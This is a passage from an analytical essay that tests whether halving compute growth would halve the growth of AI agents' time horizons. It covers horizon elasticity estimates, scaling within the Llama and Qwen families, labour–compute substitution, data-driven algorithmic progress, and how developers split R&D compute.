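The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency makes a larger difference. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, or 2.3 log points, about twice the figure that Ho and Whitfill use. Using that rate would raise λ/β to 2.0 and the predicted ratio to 1.36, so horizons should have grown about a third faster than compute. γ would have to be about 0.33 to bring the ratio back to 1. Therefore, γ and the rate of algorithmic progress can't both be much higher than the values Whitfill and colleagues use, unless compute grew more slowly than they think.

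OpenAI's own inputs may also be the wrong ones to count. Jones cautions against applying his model to a single country, since Luxembourg and Singapore also grow because of ideas from researchers elsewhere. The same caution applies to a single AI developer. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research inputs have grown more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them. If so, a broader measure would show slower growth in inputs and a higher return. A λ/β of 1.2 would make the predicted ratio exactly 1.

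Dividing growth rates is also a rough method, which Erdil and colleagues recommend only for back-of-the-envelope estimates. They find that it can mislead when λ is small, and that often no measure of research input explains the data significantly better than assuming research input has no effect (λ = 0).

The check tests whether γ and the rate of algorithmic progress are together about the right size to explain past horizon growth. The agreement between the numbers is little evidence that compute causes algorithmic progress, because λ/β is only a ratio of two historical growth rates. Whitfill and colleagues' own figure for algorithmic growth, 1.265, can't be used in this check because they calculated it from γ and the growth of time horizons.

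## Whether time horizon follows a power law in effective compute

Whitfill and colleagues test the power law by comparing models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope is γ. If algorithms also simply multiply compute, a developer with better algorithms should have a higher line with the same slope.

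### The Llama and Qwen test

Models from different years are unsuitable for this test because their algorithms differ. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that, on two benchmarks, recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones with the same training compute. Fitting one line to old and new models would overstate the effect of compute, because some of the improvement came from better algorithms.

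A model family largely avoids this problem because its developer trains several sizes of model with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They consider the remaining differences within each family minimal, including those in data quality and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

Most of the horizons in the test are imputed from other benchmarks, using a method developed by Thomas Kwa of METR. Roughly, the method uses the share of questions a model answers correctly, and the time such questions take people, to infer the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. For Llama, Whitfill and colleagues measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does, so they give those results less weight. They left the smallest Qwen model out of the results for GPQA, a set of difficult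 science questions, because even the next size up scored close to chance.

This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all of them and allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The single slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after removing the differences in level (R² = 0.906). An R² of 1 would require all the lines to be straight and parallel.

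The lines level off somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, which left the larger ones with less data for their size. The developers of the models on METR's chart have probably kept the ratio of data to model size closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for Llama's varying ratio with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's training error from its size and the amount of data. For each model, they calculated the compute needed to reach the same error with the best balance of size and data. Using that figure instead of the actual compute raised the R² to 0.949.

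A rough calculation shows why the correction straightens the lines. On the same data, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters takes about 9 times the compute, and going from 70 to 405 billion takes about 6 times. With the formula's published constants and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), those increases become about 17 times and 5 times. The first step is larger in useful compute because the small model used its compute inefficiently.

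The test covers a narrower range than "four orders of magnitude" suggests. The largest Llama model used only about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. Differences between Llama and Qwen do not help estimate the slope because each family has its own starting level.

### What an elasticity of 0.454 means

The corrected data give a γ of 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute (2^(1/0.454)), and making it ten times as long takes about 160 times as much.

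The estimate of 0.454 for γ is loose. Whitfill and colleagues' confidence interval for algorithmic progress, 0.667 to 3.614 log points a year, gives a rough idea of how loose. If all the uncertainty came from γ, the ends of that interval would correspond to γ values of about 0.59 and 0.24, and doubling the horizon would take 3 to 18 times as much effective compute. Some of the uncertainty comes from METR's horizons, so the range for γ should be narrower, but still wide.

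### A possible mechanism

There is also a theoretical reason to expect something like a power law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) relays a simple model in which a task consists of n independent steps and an agent fails each step with probability ε. The agent completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to one half gives the horizon in steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

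An agent that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% has a horizon of about 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Error rates in machine learning typically fall as a power of compute, so the horizon should rise as a power of compute. With a γ of 0.454, each halving of the error rate would take 4.6 times the effective compute.

METR's data fit the model only approximately. If steps were independent and equally difficult, the 80% horizon would be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter. Real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and an agent may consistently fail one because it lacks a particular skill.

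Under this model, the power law could also break down in two ways. If some errors persisted however much compute a developer used, ε would approach a minimum and the horizon would level off. If agents became good at noticing and repairing their mistakes, a failed step would no longer ruin the task, and the horizon could grow much faster than 1/ε.

### How far the evidence carries

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and neither relied heavily on the reinforcement learning used to train later "reasoning" models. This training rewards successful attempts, which teaches models to work through problems at length. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models.

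Reinforcement learning could change A or γ in the equation. If it makes every unit of training compute more effective by the same factor, it raises A and leaves γ unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models had the same effect as about ten times more pretraining compute (pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text). With a γ of 0.454, that would be a one-time increase in horizons to about 2.8 times their previous length. But if reinforcement learning works better in larger models, γ would be higher for current models than for the 2024 families. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published little about how reinforcement learning responds to scale, so outsiders can't yet repeat the family comparison on the models that matter most for forecasts.

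The imputed horizons are also a weakness, because Kwa's method relies on an assumed relationship between a question's length and a model's chance of answering it correctly. If that assumption is wrong, a straight trend could look curved or a curved one could look straight. Scores near chance or near perfect also give little information about the horizon, because a large difference in ability then produces only a small difference in score. The levelling off at the top might therefore come from the benchmarks as well as the models.

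METR's published horizons have a related problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so the horizons could follow a power law in compute even if the length of tasks that agents can actually complete rises in jumps.

### A curve that flattens

After correcting for the balance of size and data, Whitfill and colleagues still found some flattening. They fitted a more flexible curve, here with b and ρ as constants:

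ln Y = constants + b × (C^ρ − 1)/ρ

The elasticity is now b × C^ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the curve approaches a power law. If ρ is negative, the elasticity falls as compute grows. The estimated ρ is negative, and R² rises to 0.972.

This removes almost half of the variation that the straight line left unexplained. However, an extra parameter nearly always improves a fit, and the 30 points are not independent, because the same few models appear on several benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues call the result weak evidence of a declining elasticity. That seems fair for data from two families, but the result is the study's only direct evidence on curvature, and it counts against their main assumption.

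A small curvature has little effect within the range of the data but a large effect on extrapolations beyond it. If ρ were −0.05, for example, the elasticity would halve with every millionfold increase in compute. Taken literally, any negative ρ also implies a maximum horizon, because C^ρ shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so ln Y can never rise more than b/|ρ| above its value at C = 1. Two model families are too little evidence to conclude that time horizons have a maximum, so the curve is best read as a description of the data near the top of the range.

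This curve is also in some tension with the premise that the horizon depends only on A × C. Under that premise, better algorithms should lower the elasticity just as more compute does. When Whitfill and colleagues forecast with the curve, they lower the elasticity only as training compute grows, which probably understates the flattening. Even so, using the curve lengthens the delays they expect from a compute slowdown.

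Time horizons grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. If γ had been falling, effective compute would have had to grow faster and faster to keep that growth steady, so there is some reason to doubt that the relationship flattened strongly over those years.

### A second measure of capability

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that the index's method makes no assumption about how performance relates to training compute or task length. The index can therefore be used to check the power law without relying on imputed horizons.

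Cunningham and colleagues report that the index rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. They use a slope of about 6.5 points per log point of compute, or about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Their best guess is that this slope stays constant as effective compute grows. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the index, a constant slope supports a constant γ.

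The two slopes do not match well at first sight. With a γ of 0.454, doubling the horizon takes 1.53 natural log units of effective compute, or about 10 index points at 6.5 points per unit. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, which would imply a doubling time of about eight and a half months. METR's doubling time was about three months since 2024 and a little over four months since 2023.

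Much of the gap may arise because Cunningham and colleagues estimated the slope from a regression across models, and models with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency rose alongside compute at the rates Whitfill and colleagues estimate, each log point of training compute came with about 0.94 log points of efficiency, and the index rose by only about 3.4 points per log point of effective compute. A doubling of the horizon would then correspond to about 5 points, and the doubling time would be about four and a half months. This probably overcorrects, since small recent models weaken the link between compute and release date, but it brings the two measures much closer.

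The near-linear relationship is therefore better evidence about the shape of F than about the size of γ. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data from after 2024 that span a wide range of compute, to measure the curvature as well as the slope.

### Horizons that grow faster than a power law

Some forecasters expect the curve to bend upwards. In METR's note of January 2026, Kwa describes a "good argument" that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. A system that could do anything a person can do would not fail just because a task was long. For the horizon to go from hours to infinity in finite time, it must at some point grow faster than exponentially. If effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate, γ must then rise.

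A related argument is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might require new kinds of planning, but someone who can manage a two-month project may need to learn little more to manage a four-month one. Each doubling of the time horizon would then take less effective compute than the one before.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of several forecasts of how much effective compute a given capability will require. One of its parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. A factor of 1 gives a power law, a factor below 1 makes each doubling easier, and a factor above 1 makes it harder.

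The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the first doubling from GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours takes 4.6 times the effective compute, which corresponds to a γ of 0.454. Each later doubling takes 10% fewer, the same number of, or 10% more log points of effective compute than the one before. The table counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

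| Difficulty factor | Effective compute from 2¼ hours to a month | From a month to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,500× | 12× |
| 1 (power law) | 13,000× | 240× |
| 1.1 | 230,000× | 75,000× |

With a factor of 0.9, all future doublings together require a finite increase in effective compute. The first takes 1.53 log points, the second 1.37, the third 1.24, and the whole series sums to 15.3. The horizon would become infinite after effective compute had grown by a factor of about 4 million, which would take just under six years at the historical rate of about 2.6 log points a year.

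Critics of such curves particularly object to this property. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum, so a system that starts with a one-second horizon would reach infinity with the same increase in compute as one that starts at two hours. The curve can only be an approximation over a limited range, and there is little evidence about where that range ends. According to METR's note, changing the factor can move the model's date for an "automated coder", a system that could take over an AI developer's coding work, from 2028 to 2050. Kwa adds that there is little data on how fast growth will depart from an exponential.

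It is also doubtful that a very capable system would have an infinite horizon under METR's definition, which depends on whether an agent succeeds, not whether it does better than a person would. If even an excellent agent becomes less likely to succeed as tasks get longer, its success rate may eventually fall below 50%, and its horizon would be very long but finite. The argument also does not establish when the upward bend begins. A comment on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* suggests that growth might become faster than exponential only beyond a certain task length. The commenter gives the example of people who work on a complex codebase for a long time and can keep many details in mind at once.

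The meaning of a horizon also becomes less clear at these lengths. Kwa points out that METR's longer tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR has no tasks in which an agent consults a person while working. It is still unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. A sudden rise in the horizon might come from how researchers choose and define long tasks rather than from faster improvement in ability.

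Infinite horizons therefore give little reason to expect γ to rise at any particular level of effective compute, though they make it unwise to assume that γ can only fall. Part of the proportionality claim holds even if F curves, in either direction. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, halving compute growth from now on doubles the time it takes to reach any given level of effective compute, and so doubles the time to any given horizon. The curvature determines how much effective compute that horizon requires.

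### Algorithms that work better at large scale

All of these curves assume that effective compute is a single quantity, A × C, even though some algorithms save proportionally more compute in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations they could account for up to 2023 reduced the compute needed about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 operations, which is very small by modern standards, and about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was typical of 2023. A developer that had kept its training runs small would therefore have gained far less from the same innovations.

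An innovation of this kind changes the slope of the horizon line as well as its level. If a new algorithm's saving grows as C^δ, effective compute grows as C^(1+δ), and the measured elasticity rises from γ to γ × (1 + δ). The Llama and Qwen lines have the same slope, which is some evidence that the two families do not differ in this way. The evidence is weak because both are Transformers from the same year.

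The objection has less force for the period that METR covers, which begins after the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" one that lacked four later improvements. The two models improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The later improvements they tested thus behaved much as the product A × C requires, although most saved less than half of the compute.

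The exception is the change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Early guidance favoured large models with relatively little data, but the 2022 Chinchilla research showed that the two should grow together. Following the older advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3.7-fold gain from correcting the division for 2023 training runs, but they do not know how many developers had followed the older advice.

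Cunningham and colleagues write that these results "show conclusively" that a simple product is the wrong model. That seems too strong for the years since GPT-2, given how similarly the modern and retro Transformers scaled. Their claim could still be right for the newest methods. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with datasets, which many researchers think affect how quickly performance improves with scale, or with reinforcement learning.

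Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what is at stake. In the notation used here, they replace the product A × C with

capability = min(A, C) × C

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than C. Suppose C is 100 and A is 50, so capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect, because the training runs are too small to use the better algorithms, so capability stays at 10,000, or C², until the developer gets more compute. If C then doubles to 200 and A is already above 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000.

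| A | C | min(A, C) × C | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | Algorithms |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | Both |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | Compute |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 | Compute |

While A exceeds C, capability grows at exactly twice the growth rate of compute. Halving compute growth would therefore halve capability growth, even if algorithms kept improving at full speed without requiring any compute. Scale-dependent progress could thus replace the premise that algorithmic discoveries require compute and still make horizon growth proportional to compute growth.

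But this extreme case does not fit the history. If compute had been the limiting factor for Llama, Qwen and the models on METR's chart, comparing models within a family would already have captured the full benefit of scale. Yet at a γ of 0.454, larger training runs explain only about half the growth in horizons, and algorithms that raise performance at a given scale are the obvious candidate for the rest. A milder version, in which only some improvements depend on scale, remains possible.

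Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found scale-dependent algorithms because that is what they were looking for. A company that expects to have four times as much compute next year has little reason to study methods that work best in small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers could turn to those methods, as many academic labs already do, and progress might continue.

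It is hard to say how much such a change of direction could achieve. Gundlach and colleagues warn that methods with large benefits at scale may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer short of compute could fail to find them. Methods for small training runs would avoid this problem because researchers could test them at their intended size.

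## Whether algorithmic progress is bought with experimental compute

Halving compute growth halves horizon growth only if algorithmic progress also slows by half. Whitfill and colleagues derive that proportional slowdown by leaving researchers out of the research equation. They assume that labour, whether from people or AI systems, does not limit algorithmic progress. If a developer doubled its research staff but kept its compute the same, its algorithms would improve no faster. Researchers are still necessary on this view, but there are always enough of them to use the compute available for experiments.

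### Is compute or labour the limit?

The main argument for the premise is that new ideas are easy to come up with but take a lot of compute to test. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many new methods look good in small training runs but not in large ones. Other methods only start to work at scale. Training models on human feedback, or to reason at length, would probably have achieved little with a model as small as GPT-2, so developers needed larger models to learn that these methods were worth using. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found, roughly, that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

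However, researchers can make up for some missing compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a larger staff could design experiments more carefully, choose better ones to run, and learn more from small runs.

Developers' spending also suggests that labour matters. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. A company probably wouldn't pay so much for an input that did not limit its progress, although some of those salaries went to people who do no research. When Ho and Whitfill count only research staff, but include their shares in the company and a wider range of research costs, labour makes up about a quarter of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. The premise is therefore probably not strictly true, but it may still be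 a good approximation.

### Adding staff to the equation

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add the number of researchers, L, to the research equation. They replace experimental compute with a Cobb–Douglas mix of compute and labour, E^(1−w) × L^w, where w is the weight on labour. With this mix, 1% more researchers raises research input by w%, and 1% more compute raises it by (1 − w)%. Horizon growth in the steady state becomes:

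g_Y = γ × [g_C + (λ/β) × ((1 − w) × g_E + w × g_L)]

They set w at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, and assume staff grows 1.6-fold a year (0.47 log points). With these values, they calculate that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

These inputs give a slightly smaller fall. If compute grows by 1.35 log points a year, the terms in the square brackets are 1.35 for larger training runs, 0.42 for more experiments and 0.30 for more staff, which add up to 2.07. Halving compute growth halves the first two terms, which removes 0.89, or 43% of the total. The fall is 42% if compute grows 3.5-fold a year and 43% if it grows 4.5-fold. Compute would have to grow almost eightfold a year for the fall to reach 45%.

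The appendix also appears to reverse the weights. It cites Ho and Whitfill for a weight of 0.67 on labour, but in their post 0.67 is the weight on compute, which leaves 0.33 for labour. Staff growth is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill use 0.85 log points a year for OpenAI, or 2.3-fold, and Tadepalli cites an estimate of 2.4-fold for AI developers since the release of ChatGPT. These figures count all employees, so research staff may have grown more slowly if companies mostly hired people to sell and run their products.

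The table shows the effect of halving compute growth while staff keeps growing at its old rate. The ranges cover compute growth of 3.5- to 4.5-fold a year before the slowdown.

| Weight on labour | Staff growth a year | Fall in horizon growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (Whitfill and colleagues' appendix) | 1.6× | 42–43% |
| 0.67 | 2.4× | 37–39% |
| 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.6× | 47% |
| 0.33 | 2.4× | 44–45% |

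The last two rows are more credible because spending data support a weight of about a third on labour. The published figure of 45% is therefore about right, though it does not match the inputs given with it. If the Cobb–Douglas mix describes AI research well, hiring makes little difference to the proportionality claim, partly because labour affects only algorithmic progress, while compute also makes larger training runs possible.

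### Substitutes and complements

The Cobb–Douglas mix assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is exactly 1. Economists use σ to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

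Suppose a developer has 100 times as much research labour but no more compute, and the two inputs start with equal weight. Research input rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58, tenfold if σ is 1, and about twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, research input does not rise, because every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

Even if labour and compute are complements, more labour can speed up algorithmic progress a lot before compute becomes the limit, and how much depends on σ. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of labour would speed up algorithmic progress about 30-fold. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from a model of AI's effect on the economy, and with equal weights this would limit the gain to about threefold.

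For the proportionality claim, the growth rates of compute and staff matter more. If the two are complements, research input eventually grows only as fast as the slower-growing one. Compute has grown faster than staff, so strong complementarity would mean that staff has limited the growth of research input, contrary to the premise. If they are substitutes, research input eventually grows as fast as the faster-growing one, and the premise becomes more accurate over time as compute accounts for a growing share of research input.

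The next table shows the long-run effect of halving compute growth from 1.35 log points a year, assuming that algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.265 log points a year before the slowdown and that this growth rate changes in proportion to the growth rate of research input.

| Relationship between staff and compute | Fall if staff grows 1.6× a year | Fall if staff grows 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 26% | 37% |
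| Substitutes | 50% | 43% |

In the 26% case, staff grows more slowly than compute both before and after the slowdown, so the rate of algorithmic progress does not change. In the 43% case, staff starts to grow faster than compute after the slowdown and becomes the main source of progress. These are long-run results, and research input could take years to approach them.

### An estimate from four AI developers

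Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how developers responded to changing prices. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute and labour are substitutes, compute per employee should have risen by a larger percentage than the relative price of labour. They tested this on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

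They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The result was a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, E/C, rather than the amount of compute. If a company's experimental compute and the size of its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This specification gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would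 mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

The two answers differ because the price of compute fell, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Under the first specification, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for labor. Under the second, experiments had become more expensive, and companies spent more on them because they could not do without them.

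The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, or nine times as much as final training runs. The first estimate of σ would be the same for any constant ratio, but there is little reason to think the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

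This assumption is even more damaging to the second estimate, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, once as the source of E and once as a control. Once the regression adjusts for it, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows only that headcount hardly moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. For the same reason, the R² of 0.98 is not much evidence for the regression.

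The first estimate is not very stable either. Whitfill and Wu got 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, using only data from 2020 onwards. A different way of calculating compute prices gave 0.89, just low enough to imply complements. Wages, compute and headcount all rose over the period, so the regression could partly reflect shared trends. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which specification is correct.

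Even if the second specification were correct, it would not support the proportionality claim. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of R&D compute. The number of frontier-scale experiments then stays the same whether compute grows quickly or slowly, so a slowdown in compute growth would not reduce algorithmic progress. This specification is also hard to reconcile with the past, because in Jones's model a constant number of experiments would lead to slower and slower progress, while researchers who estimate algorithmic efficiency usually assume steady growth.

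If tests have to grow in step with training runs, more R&D compute does not let researchers run more tests. This is a problem for the argument that the need to test methods at scale makes compute the limit. Proportionality requires the total amount of experimental compute to matter, for instance because researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size.

Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually work well, researchers could develop algorithms without much compute. But testing this at the frontier would require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

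### Progress from better data

The usual measures of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these gains account for most of the measured progress. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen 3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions resembling those in benchmarks.

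Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence for the claim. He suggests testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute, to see where the gains come from. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that isolate the contribution of data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small experiment of this kind. It combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations per training run. The resulting models were tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it by about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold in total. Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold reduction, so some of the savings overlap.

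The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest Llama 3.1 model used more than a million times as much compute as the experiment's largest training run. Small models have limited capacity, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Many improvements in model design also matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

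Whether progress from data requires compute depends on how developers get the data. The premise that progress requires experimental compute holds fairly well for filtering web pages. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that researchers could find many of the past improvements by training models on different datasets and comparing the results, which takes experimental compute.

Generating synthetic data also requires compute, which standard estimates can omit. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from an earlier language model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, but this apparent efficiency gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If growth in compute slowed, developers would have fewer new large models to distill or generate data from.

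Data from human experts is different because it mainly requires money and people's time. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. Developers also pay for simulated websites, browsers and computer systems in which agents can practise. This spending could continue through a chip shortage, and might increase if developers had money left over. It would probably fall if investors lost confidence in AI.

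A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Data accounts for about 66% of the combined gains in the experiment, measured in logarithms. If the share is the same for frontier models, and all algorithmic progress except the part from data responds to compute, then halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by 34%. The actual fall would probably be larger, because filtering and synthetic data both use compute.

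### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used more than 200 models to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to predict text equally well. It covers only pretraining and predates reasoning models, so it is useful mainly as a historical estimate. Epoch AI's later estimate of sixfold progress a year is based on its capabilities index.

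Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated in 2025 how quickly the compute needed to match an older model's capabilities falls. His median estimate was a 16-fold reduction each year, and his overall guess was 20-fold.

| Estimate | Progress a year | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | Compute needed to predict text equally well, pretraining only |
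| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | Horizon growth that training compute does not explain |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) | Compute needed for the same overall benchmark performance |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | All training, including post-training |
| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | Compute needed to catch up with older models |

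Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train on a stronger model's output and already knows that the capability is achievable. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to match an existing model without helping anyone build a better one. Scher's figure is therefore probably too high for forecasting the longest time horizons.

Comparing individual models can also give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

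Estimates based on pretraining alone tend to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to run a model that achieves a given score on difficult science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. This estimate is for inference, so it is not directly comparable with estimates of A.

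Whitfill and colleagues' estimate has the advantage of measuring progress in time horizons, and it includes some improvements from post-training. However, it depends heavily on the horizon elasticity. Algorithmic growth is the remainder in their calculation:

g_A = g_Y / γ − g_C

The 3.5-fold figure assumes a γ of 0.454. If γ is lower, additional compute lengthens the horizon less, so algorithms must have improved faster to produce the same growth. A γ of 0.38 implies about sixfold progress a year, 0.33 implies nearly tenfold, and 0.29 implies about 16-fold. A γ of 0.6 implies less than twofold progress. At 0.88, training compute would explain all horizon growth and algorithms would not have improved.

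Progress of 3- to 16-fold a year therefore corresponds to a γ of about 0.29 to 0.49. Every value in that range is consistent with the data from the two model families used to estimate γ. The remainder that the calculation counts as algorithmic progress also includes anything else that lengthened horizons, such as better tools for agents or more inference compute per task, so some of it may come from neither research nor data.

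If compute and staff jointly produce algorithmic progress, the rate of that progress has much less effect on how far a compute slowdown cuts horizon growth. When labour has a weight of 0.33 in producing progress and staff grows 2.4-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 44% if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, and by 42% if they improve tenfold. If algorithms improve regardless of compute, the cut is 26% at the 3.5-fold rate and 18% at the tenfold rate.

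## Which compute has to grow, and what the faster growth since 2024 shows

Many discussions of the claim refer to training compute, because outsiders can estimate it more easily than the rest of a developer's compute. But Whitfill and colleagues' equation uses the growth rate of total R&D compute, and final training runs are a small part of that. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and time horizons grew faster than before, yet the training compute of the best models rose only slowly.

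### How developers divide their R&D compute

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024. According to press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors, the company spent $1.8 billion that year on running its models and $3 billion on training compute. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch assumes it was spread over two years, so it puts research compute at $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, at $5 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10% of the R&D total.

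The largest of those models was GPT-4.5. The estimate assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the highest values give a cost of about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute. The investor documents are weaker evidence because they date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of the year.

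Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, whose training cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that model's family, MiniMax's share is about 12%.

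These are shares of spending. The shares of computation are probably less lopsided, because research leaves chips idle more often than final training does, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If a dollar of research buys half as much computation as a dollar of final training, final runs take 18% of OpenAI's R&D computation instead of 10%. If it buys a third as much, final runs take 25%.

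Each estimate also covers only about a year, which is too short to test the derivation's assumption that the shares stay constant over time. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of R&D spending as one of the biggest unknowns that AI developers could clear up.

### The correction term

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues work out what happens when the shares change. With s_C and s_E as the shares of training and experiments in R&D compute, the equation for horizon growth becomes:

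g_Y = γ × [(1 + λ/β) × g_(E+C) + ε]

ε = (s_E − (λ/β) × s_C) × (g_C − g_E)

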